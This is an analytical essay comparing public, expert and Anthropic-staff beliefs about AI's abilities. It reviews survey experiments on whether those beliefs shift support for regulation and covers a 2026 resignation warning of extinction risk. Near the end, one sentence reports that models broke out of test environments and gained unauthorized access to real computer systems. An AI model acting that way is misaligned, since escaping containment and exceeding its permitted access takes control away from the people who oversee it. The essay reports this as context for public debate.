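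The staff and the public agree about what AI can do today, which weighs against the crudest version of this objection, that the staff talk up the product to make money. People doing that would normally exaggerate its present ability too. The agreement fits selection better, because a person can find today's AI mediocre, expect it to transform the world by 2030, and join Anthropic for that reason. To separate selection from experience, researchers would have to give the staff's tools to randomly chosen outsiders for several months and then survey both groups again.

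The 28 and 75 percent have another problem, because the people who gave these answers do different jobs. The nurse from earlier sections might expect AI to take over her records but not the washing, lifting and injections, and answer 20 percent. A programmer at Anthropic might answer 80 percent. They could both be right, and each could agree with the other. Suppose everyone believes that AI will be able to do 75 percent of a job like those at Anthropic and 15 percent of a job done mostly by hand. If 22 percent of Americans have the first kind of job and 78 percent the second, the national average is

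0.22 × 75 + 0.78 × 15 ≈ 28 percent.

The whole gap would then exist without any disagreement about AI. Disagreement probably explains part of the real gap, but some of it must come from the mix of jobs. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids this problem because it is about the same thing for everyone, so the 39 and 91 percent are much better evidence that the two groups disagree.

These forecasts are still hard to score. The adults' forecasts for 2027 will be the first that anyone can check, but people may not agree on what counts as a Nobel-level discovery by an AI. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on AI that predicts the structure of proteins. Some people would already count this as such a discovery, while others would credit it to the people who built the system.

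### Where people think AI already matches them

In a late 2025 survey called the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks "today". For research, 75 percent thought AI was at least as good as humans. Even for service and support, which had the lowest figure, 44 percent thought so.

The results may overstate how good people think AI is, because the scale had five points and Anthropic counted the top three as "as good or better". Anyone who chose the middle point therefore counted as thinking that AI matches humans. In the polls that Roser compared, over a third of people chose the middle answer when they could, and some of them probably had no firm opinion. However, Anthropic kept "don't know" answers in the total here, which lowers the percentages, but dropped them in the 2026 survey.

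Many people who rate AI highly don't want it at work. Nearly half of the respondents didn't want AI involved in their own jobs even for research and data analysis. Across the 14 tasks, however, people were more willing to use AI for those they thought it did well. Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy rated AI as less capable but were slightly keener to use it. The two findings are compatible because Tully and colleagues compared people, while Anthropic compared tasks.

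### A gap in optimism

Pew's comparison of the public with experts is easy to mistake for evidence about capability. In August 2024 it surveyed 5,410 US adults from its randomly recruited panel. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 experts, whom it found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report large differences:

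| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |

Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam about its surveys in September 2025, published a summary that describes a "night and day" gap between the public and AI insiders in optimism about AI's effects. But a person can expect bad effects precisely because AI is capable. The public is more likely than the experts to expect job losses, and if that were a measure of how capable people think AI will become, the public would seem to expect more capable AI than the experts do.

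Pew's questions about particular occupations come closer to measuring beliefs about AI's ability. About three-quarters of both the experts and the public expected fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, 62 percent of experts and 33 percent of the public did. The experts may have known more about self-driving trucks, or the public may have doubted that the law would allow them. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors, though fewer than half did. If these answers reflect beliefs about ability, the public expects less of AI than experts do in some jobs and more in others.

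The experts also disagreed among themselves. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Sixty-three percent of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of the female experts. These differences are a reason to be careful about treating the staff of one company as representative of people who know about AI, although the questions weren't about what AI can do.

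Although the public and the experts had different hopes for AI, both worried more that the government would regulate it too little than too much. Similar shares, 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts, were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI.

### When the public expected AI sooner than researchers did

In 2018, the gap between public and expert forecasts was the reverse of today's. That year, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans for *High-level machine intelligence* and asked how likely it was that machines would become able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answer was 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068.

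To compare these answers with a 2016 survey of AI researchers, Zhang and Dafoe used that survey's method to combine the public's forecasts into a single curve. The public's curve reached 50 percent in 2026, and the researchers' in 2061. Americans with a degree in computer science or engineering were only slightly more cautious than the rest, with a median answer of 50 percent by 2028.

The two surveys used different definitions. The researchers forecast when machines would be better than all humans at all tasks, which should take longer. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains much of the 35-year gap, partly because they found similar results in a 2017 pilot survey, which they write used the researchers' definition. But the definition they quote from the pilot requires only "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also easier to reach than being better than everyone. A study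 by Toby Walsh that they also cite is more convincing. The median reader of a news article about AI in that study gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2039, and the median expert by 2061.

By December 2026, machines couldn't do almost every job better than the median person, but that doesn't refute a 50 percent forecast. Since 2018, some forecasters have moved much closer to what the public expected then. In early 2025, the median date for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2031. Definitions differ again, but that is five years after the public's date and thirty before the researchers'.

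The public's answers in 2018 probably don't show foresight, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet and people had little evidence to go on. People with no idea may answer "fifty-fifty", and if many did, the median would be close to 54 percent whatever the question. But respondents gave higher answers for later dates, so many of them must have given the timing at least some thought.

A Swedish survey seems to show a far more doubtful public. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited 4,046 randomly chosen adults to take part in 2024, and 1,026 did. They answered whether AI would or would not lead to each of six developments:

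| Development | Expect it to happen |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major rise in unemployment | 40.9% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% |

Only 28 percent of Swedes thought that human-level AI would ever arrive, and most of those who did expected it to take more than 20 years. They expected medical breakthroughs within six to ten years.

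The difference between the American and Swedish results is probably smaller than it looks. Swedes had to choose between "will" and "will not", while Americans gave a probability. If everyone in a country thought there was a 40 percent chance of human-level AI, nobody would answer "will" to the Swedish question, but the average answer to the American question would be 40 percent. Similarly, the 39 percent of US adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a share of people, and the average American might put the odds higher or lower.

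More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that match humans at every job, so some respondents must have expected the first but not the second. Their answers may be consistent, because "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and cutting hair, and a machine could outwit every government without being able to do either. Fors Connolly and colleagues call the question about jobs a measure of artificial general intelligence, but many of their respondents may have been thinking about whether robots could do manual work.

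### What chatbots tell people about AI's future

Chatbots may affect what people expect, because they tend to express more optimism about human-level AI than people do. A user who asks one when such AI will arrive gets a fluent answer from something that seems to be an authority on the subject, but the model has no inside knowledge. It learned from text that includes company forecasts and science fiction, and a company that sells AI trained it further.

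No one knows how much this influences people. Researchers have tested how hearing a forecast affects people's support for regulation, but a sentence in a chat may have less effect than a forecast by named experts, or more if the user sees it every week. If chatbots do raise expectations, the effect should be strongest among people who use them all day, and Anthropic's staff are probably among the heaviest users.

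### Does the public underestimate AI?

The claim that the public underestimates what AI will do by 2030 depends on trusting insiders' forecasts over the public's. US adults expect less than Anthropic's staff do. The public also expected AI to assist a smaller share of work hours by 2030 than the experts in the Stanford report did. Insiders have better tools and see new models earlier, so their higher forecasts are some reason to think the public's are too low. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 were also insiders, and the dates they predicted now look much too late. Anthropic's staff could make the opposite mistake and expect too much, for the reasons already given.

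The public's forecasts may also be too low on one question and right on another. For example, a worker could be wrong to doubt that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still be right that it won't be able to do much of her job.

Tests are a better measure of AI's present ability than anyone's opinion, and by that measure many Americans overestimated AI in late 2025. That October, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched a professional on 2.5 percent of freelance projects. Within two months, between 44 and 75 percent of Americans rated AI at least as good as humans at each of Anthropic's 14 tasks. Respondents may have been right if they were thinking of looking up a fact, but they were badly wrong if they were thinking of whole projects.

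## Whether changing beliefs about AI changes support for regulation: the experiments

Correcting people who underestimate or overestimate AI will affect the safety debate only if it changes the rules they want. Many people assume that voters would demand more oversight if they learned how capable AI is, or how soon it will become more capable. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by giving randomly chosen people a forecast, a demonstration or a political text and then asking them what the government should do.

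For the assumption to hold, a message has to change a capability belief, and that change has to affect support for oversight. If the message moves the average belief by *a* points and each point moves support by *b* points, support moves by *a* × *b* points. Suppose people estimate how many of 100 freelance projects AI could complete, and an article raises their average estimate from 20 to 30. If every 10-point increase adds 2 percentage points to the share who want mandatory safety testing, the article would raise that share by 2 points. An ordinary survey experiment would probably miss this effect, because reliably detecting a 2-point difference takes nearly 10,000 people in each group.

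When an experiment finds no change in support, people may have disbelieved the message, believed it without wanting new rules, or changed their minds too little for the sample to show it. A message can also change support without changing beliefs about what AI can do. For example, a gloomy article might make readers want politicians to act just by reminding them that the issue exists.

### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

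The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more protection when they hear that AI will take jobs soon. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read a forecast of job losses from "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. One group read that this would happen by 2026, one by 2030 and one by 2060.

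UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the experiment, which took place in March 2024. In each text, experts predicted that AI and robots could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and rated how worried they were. They also gave their views on policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

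Earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about job losses or more supportive of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, people who had read any forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

The forecasts seem to have failed partly because they didn't change readers' beliefs much. UC Merced reports that readers predicted automation somewhat sooner, but their views on when job losses would occur didn't change meaningfully. If someone reads that AI will replace workers by 2026 and still expects it in the 2040s, the experiment can't show what that person would want after believing the forecast.

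Zhang had earlier run a series of studies that gave people information about the risk of automation, either to jobs in general or to their own job. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report in *Rage Against the Machine?* that the information changed people's factual beliefs but had no effect on the policies they preferred. This is better evidence than the newer experiment that changing beliefs does not change policy preferences, although those beliefs were about the risk of losing work rather than about what AI can do.

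A single forecast date is also sooner than some people expect and later than others expect. For someone who expects AI to take most jobs by 2028, a forecast of 2030 is mildly reassuring. In the 2018 survey, the median American gave slightly better than even odds that machines would be that capable by 2028. If opinions hadn't changed much by 2024, the 2030 forecast roughly matched what many participants already thought, and the 2060 forecast was about three decades later than they expected.

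Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the US and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect the labor market, which reduced their concerns. The effect on the policies people wanted depended on what they had previously believed about the future of work, and it ran in opposite directions for different groups. If half of a sample became 6 points more supportive of a policy and the other half 6 points less, the average would not change.

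### What 610 people per group can show

Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each of their four groups. For a yes/no question on which opinion is evenly split, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(0.25/*n*₁ + 0.25/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which a result must exceed to pass the usual 5 percent threshold, and 0.84, which makes it likely to do so four times in five. With 610 people in each group, the formula gives 8 points.

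Menon and Zhang could therefore reliably have detected a rise in support for retraining from 50 to 58 percent, but they would have missed a rise from 50 to 54 about seven times in ten. Combining the three groups that read forecasts gives 1,830 people to compare with 610 controls, which lowers the detectable difference only to 6.5 points because the control group stays the same size. Asking for ratings on a scale instead of a yes or no also helps a little. Groups of 610 can then reliably detect a shift of 0.16 standard deviations, which would move about 6 in 100 people across the middle of the scale.

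The results are good evidence that moving the date forward doesn't greatly increase support for basic income or retraining. They are still compatible with a rise of a few points, which could decide a close vote.

### Why the latest date worried people most

Only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about losing a job. UC Merced also says in the same article that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but this is hard to reconcile with that result and with the study's abstract.

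Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the 2060 forecast more credible. In March 2024, a nurse who had seen a chatbot invent a reference might have laughed at a forecast that AI would replace her by 2026, and dismissed the experts altogether. She would have had less reason to doubt a forecast for 2060, so she might have accepted that AI could replace nurses at all. Suppose that if she fully believed either forecast, the 2026 one would worry her twice as much, but that she finds the 2060 one five times as believable. If her worry is proportional to how believable she finds a forecast, the 2060 one will worry her two and a half times as much.

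This explanation is reasonable, but Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their experiment didn't examine how credible people found the forecasts. The 2018 survey also gives some reason to doubt it, because people in that survey found early dates quite plausible, although many of them may have been guessing.

Chance could also have produced the pattern. If none of the three forecasts had any effect, the probability that at least one would appear significant at the 5 percent level is about 14 percent for a single outcome, and higher across several outcomes. A significant result only for 2060 also doesn't show that this forecast worried people more than the others did. If the 2060 forecast had raised the share of worried people by 6 points and the 2026 forecast by 5, only the 2060 result would have been significant, because the threshold for groups of this size is about 5.6 points.

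The people who doubted the earliest forecast were right, because AI had not replaced nurses, teachers or legal clerks by December 2026. A safety campaign that had relied on that date would now have to explain a failed prediction.

### Demonstrations and hands-on use

In *What If You See It?* (2025), an unpublished study, Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation, so the workers could see what AI can do without having to trust a forecaster. According to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution. They don't give the size or direction of the effect, but they contrast the study with their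 own as evidence that people respond to threats to their own jobs, which suggests that support for restrictions rose.

Among the experiments on policy, this one probably comes closest to changing a capability belief. A nurse can judge a model's summary of a patient's condition much better than a forecast about 2030. But a video of one success doesn't necessarily make her beliefs more accurate. People tend to carry an impression from one task to others, so a video that corrects her underestimate of the model on one task might also lead her to believe, wrongly, that it could do most of her job.

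In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. All of them had ChatGPT accounts, but only 30 percent used it every week and 23 percent never did.

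Haslberger and colleagues predicted in their registered plan that people who used ChatGPT would be more afraid of losing their jobs and would think worse of AI. The users were no more afraid for their jobs than the control group, and they thought better of AI. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see it as beneficial to people like them or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

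The vast majority of the users rated ChatGPT as useful, so using it probably raised their opinion of its abilities, although the study didn't measure this directly. If so, believing that AI is more capable went with less support for restricting it, contrary to the common assumption. The tasks may explain this, since someone who has just received help with an awkward email has seen a harmless use of AI. The same person might react differently after watching an AI agent break into a company's network.

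The size of these effects is uncertain. With groups of about 500, a measured drop of 8 points in support for limits could reflect a true drop of anywhere from 2 to 14 points. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because an estimate has to be large to reach statistical significance.

ChatGPT users wanted fewer limits on AI but gave more support to government training for everyone who wants to improve their skills. That increase came entirely from men, whose support rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users felt safe themselves but thought others might need help. The researchers hadn't registered this explanation beforehand, so it still needs to be tested separately.

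### A politician's warning

In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues tested political messages on a much larger sample of 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Each person read either one of three statements by an imaginary politician (about 2,700 people per statement) or none (3,304 people). In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

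Without a statement, 64 percent of people thought that politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about it. The table gives the change in percentage points after each statement:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
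| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

The 6.7-point effect is solid, since a comparison of this size can reliably detect a difference of less than 4 points. An experiment as small as Menon and Zhang's would have missed it about one time in three. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the US and 2.7 in Germany, although Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in the three countries. The German increase could be due to chance, but the gap between Germany and Italy is larger than chance would usually produce.

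It is less clear why the statement worked. A politician who predicts that AI will destroy jobs and promises to protect workers is giving readers both a forecast and a recommendation, and some readers may have accepted the recommendation without changing their own forecast. The statements also had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology.

The answers about particular policies also suggest that something other than beliefs affected support. Participants could choose any of nine policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education, and by similar amounts. If support had followed from beliefs about AI's effects, the optimistic and pessimistic statements would probably have moved it in different directions. Reading any politician's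 statement about AI may have made people more willing to choose a policy. The answers on two other policies did fit the statements, though. Readers of the pessimistic statement were more willing to tax companies' robots than readers of the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by 3 to 4 points, while the pessimistic one had no clear effect on it.

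Wanting politicians to act didn't make people more willing to act themselves. The pessimistic statement changed willingness to sign a petition by less than a point, and judging by the standard error, a true increase of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The other two statements reduced willingness, mostly among people who had no clear opinion beforehand. About 3 percent of participants signed the petition on Change.org, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Battiston and colleagues couldn't link signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows only how the statements affected intentions.

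The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. With roughly 750 people per group, they would very probably have noticed if the effects had lasted in full, but they could easily have missed effects half as large. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government fell, so participants had heard plenty of other political messages.

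The statements influenced people who disagreed with them. The drop in demand for intervention after the optimistic statement came entirely from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the rise in concern about job losses after the other two statements came mostly from optimists. The effects were about twice as large among participants who made few mistakes on questions about the text. This suggests that people hadn't already made up their minds, though attentive readers may differ from others in many ways.

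### Who supports regulation

Observational surveys show which beliefs tend to go with support for regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 AIMS survey of US adults, which asked about slowing down AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of both, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies or AI systems were less supportive.

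Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. In all seven countries, the average respondent agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was stronger among people who thought AI risky or who knew more about it, and it rose with age, education and income. Neither political ideology nor trust in technology firms or the government made a clear difference.

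The two studies have conflicting results on trust, perhaps because their questions differed. A person who trusts AI companies can accept that AI "requires regulation" and still oppose a ban. The studies also covered different countries and years. But in both, people who saw more risk were more supportive of regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey also included an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. These differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 points, from about 44 to 56 percent, roughly four times the effect of either other feature. In China, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

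People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, favored safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg call such perceptions an important mechanism behind people's preferences, but they can't establish this because they randomly varied the proposals and not anyone's perception of risk. Their design can show that a focus on safety makes a proposal more popular. But someone who distrusts all large companies, for example, may think AI is dangerous and want strict rules because of that distrust, and a better estimate of what AI can do would change neither opinion.

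### Why perceived risk is not perceived ability

It is tempting to read these results as evidence that people who think AI is powerful want it regulated. But AI can seem dangerous either because it works or because it doesn't. Let *c* be the share of tasks that a person thinks a system can do properly, *h* the harm she expects from a task it can do, and *k* the harm she expects when people rely on it for a task it can't. The risk she perceives is then roughly

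*R* = *c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × *k*.

Raising *c* increases perceived risk if *h* is larger than *k*, and reduces it if *k* is larger than *h*.

Suppose the nurse and a colleague both think that AI can do half the tasks they have in mind. The nurse mostly fears wrong doses, so her *h* is 2 and her *k* is 10 on some scale of harm. The colleague mostly fears that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals, so her *h* is 10 and her *k* is 2. Both perceive a risk of 6. They then learn that AI can do 80 percent of the tasks. The nurse's perceived risk falls to 3.6, and her colleague's rises to 8.4. A survey of equal numbers of people like the nurse and people like her colleague would find no change in average perceived risk, although everyone had believed the news and responded sensibly.

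This model is simple, but surveys find both fear that AI will fail and fear that it will succeed. In Pew's survey, two-thirds of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, which is a fear of failure. Many of those who expect job losses presumably fear that AI will succeed. In Tully and colleagues' study, people with low AI literacy thought AI was less capable and were also more afraid of it. We therefore can't tell from a correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation whether people who learned that AI is more capable than they thought would want more regulation or less.

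### Retraining, basic income and safety testing

The policies in these experiments also address different problems. Retraining and a basic income help workers whose jobs disappear, but neither would stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make weapons. Requiring companies to test their models for such abilities before release might prevent that, but it wouldn't save the job of a legal clerk whose work a safe model can do.

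People treat these policies differently too. Using ChatGPT raised support for training and lowered support for limits on AI in the same participants. Haslberger and colleagues would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether contact with AI makes people want more from the government if they had measured only training or only limits. They also cite an experiment by Aina Gallego and colleagues in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

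In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko measured support for regulating AI after giving people information about its effects on work. Bullock and colleagues report that information about AI replacing jobs increased this support among people who knew more about technology. Battiston and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in the effects of their statements between people who knew how language models work and people who didn't.

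"Regulating AI" can mean several things. Someone who has just read about job losses may be thinking of rules that keep employers from replacing staff with AI. To find out whether people want safety oversight, researchers have to ask about it specifically, for example whether the government should be able to block the release of a model that fails a safety test.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have both corrected a belief about what AI can do and measured the effect on support for safety oversight. Several have done something close:

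| Study | Belief or experience it tried to change | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | When AI will replace workers | Retraining, basic income, limits on automation |
| Anelli and colleagues | Whether AI can do one's main task | Automation tax, AI regulation, redistribution |
| Haslberger and colleagues | First-hand experience of ChatGPT | Limits on AI, training, jobs, benefits |
| Battiston and colleagues | How AI will affect the economy | Any intervention, nine policies, petitions |

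The best model for correcting the belief comes from research on business. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) asked respondents to estimate how much of the work in four tax and accounting occupations software could do. It then showed some of them a chart comparing their estimates with expert assessments, and let everyone revise their answers. The questions that followed were about hiring, wages and profits, not policy. Humlum and Vestergaard's *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, a study of who adopts ChatGPT, also used expert assessments as its information treatment, in this case of how much time ChatGPT saves on particular tasks.

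Among registered trials, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) has the title closest to this section's question. Participants watch an economics video about technologies that replace workers, technologies that make workers more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem. The outcomes include an index of support for AI-specific regulation. However, the videos don't teach what AI can do, and the listed outcomes include no estimate of its abilities. Bottan and Preuss planned to survey 1,500 people in June 2026, and that month's registry entry had no results. With about 500 people per video, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more on a yes/no question.

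*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk of automation in their own jobs and measures their economic anxiety and support for public policies. This comes closer to testing beliefs about what AI can do, but the risk to a job also depends on employers, customers and the law. In *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, another registered trial, participants read about 80 words saying that AI will replace workers, make them more productive or require new skills, and then answer questions about policies such as unemployment benefits and a minimum income. The University of Zurich experiment tested whether warnings of human extinction distract people from AI's present harms.

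The missing experiment could use the freelance projects from the Remote Labor Index. Participants would first estimate how many of 100 projects the best AI can complete. A random half would then learn that it can complete about 41, while the other half would read an unrelated fact. Everyone would then give a new estimate and say whether they support mandatory safety tests, government power to block a release, and a slowdown in development. In the informed half, people who had guessed 10 would learn that AI is more capable than they thought, and people who had guessed 70 would learn that it is less capable. If capability beliefs drive support for oversight, the correction should move support in these two groups in opposite directions. If both groups became more supportive, it would be more likely that the survey had reminded them of the issue.

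Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that people who guess too low are off by 30 points on average and correct half of the error, and that every 10 points of belief change support by 2 points. The correction would then change their support by 3 points, and detecting that would take about 4,400 people in each half. The researchers would also need the same number of people who guess too high, for a total of about 17,500. With 610 people per group, they would detect the effect less than one time in five.

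High existing support is another difficulty. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, US voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. A message can't add much to support that is already near its maximum, and people who already agree can't show that they now agree more strongly. Researchers could avoid this problem by having participants choose between proposals, as Lundgren and Tallberg did. Someone who favors every kind of regulation would then still have to decide how much innovation to give up for safety.

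## Warnings of human extinction: the distraction experiment and the polls of 2026

Critics of the AI companies argue that warnings of human extinction do harm whether or not they change the rules people want for AI. They say the warnings make AI look more powerful than it is and distract people from the damage it already does. In 2025, two political scientists published a test of whether the warnings distract people in this way. In 2026, a resignation at Anthropic brought the warnings to a mass audience.

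### The distraction argument

The argument has mostly appeared in interviews, editorials and blog posts. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected these and set the reasoning out in steps. By existential risk they mean a risk of human extinction. Critics attribute four effects to talk of this risk:

- It increases hype and investment.
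- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies turn public debate toward the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

If it does all this, the argument concludes, it distracts from present harms such as misinformation, biased software and loss of privacy.

The point about hype concerns what people believe AI can do. A company that warns its technology could end civilization is also telling people that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Someone who believes the warning might then overestimate the chatbot on their phone.

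Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that the warnings cause these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. They also note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction alongside the executives. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so they aren't neutral. Their objection is fair, but it shows only that the critics haven't proved their case. Even if ChatGPT explains most of the new investment, frightening talk could explain some of the rest.

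### Testing whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other fears

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, tests whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. It reports three pre-registered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

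The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. They were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction. These results are evidence against the distraction argument, at least as a claim about what ordinary people care about.

The experiments could still have missed a small distraction effect. They averaged 3,600 participants each, so each of the three kinds of headline had at most about 1,200 readers per experiment, on average. By the formula in the previous section, comparing groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more on a yes/no question. Pooling all three experiments would lower this threshold to about 3 points. Reading a few headlines is also a much weaker influence than weeks of news.

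The bigger limitation is that concern has no fixed total. A participant can give the highest rating to both extinction and biased software, but newspapers have limited front-page space, foundations have limited money, and legislators can hold only so many hearings. Warnings of extinction could therefore draw money, news coverage and political attention away from present harms even if every voter still cared about both.

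Warnings of extinction could also draw more attention to present harms. Suppose that newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI risk, 10 of them about extinction. After a dramatic warning they publish 300, 120 of them about extinction. The share about present harms has dropped from 90 to 60 percent, but the number of such articles has doubled from 90 to 180. Whether this counts as distraction depends on whether the share or the number matters more. For legislators it may be the share, because their time is limited. Researchers could test these claims far better by counting hearings, grants and articles before and after a major warning than by asking the public how worried it is.

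The experiments also don't test the charge of inflated beliefs, because Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask participants what they thought AI could do. People may worry more about catastrophe because they now expect future systems to be more capable, or only because somebody has just reminded them of the subject.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

By the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies were already warning of danger. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, wrote in early September that he was asking himself for the first time whether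 things were moving too fast.

Hours later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans and can build even better AI.

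Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time was different because two people still at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

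Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, put the post's total at 159 million views by September 10. One user can account for several views, but Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press (AP) story, reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground. He thinks a year of AI breakthroughs and security incidents had dried the ground out. He also observes that the view that reached the public was one of the most extreme, a moderate probability of mass extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that within days the heads of AI companies were themselves calling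 for a slowdown.

### The polls before and after

Many Americans already thought that AI could wipe out humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3. Of those voters, 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI, only about 2 percent thought it was likely and did name AI. "Don't care" is a harsh summary, though, because a voter who can't pay the rent may name housing and health care and still care about extinction.

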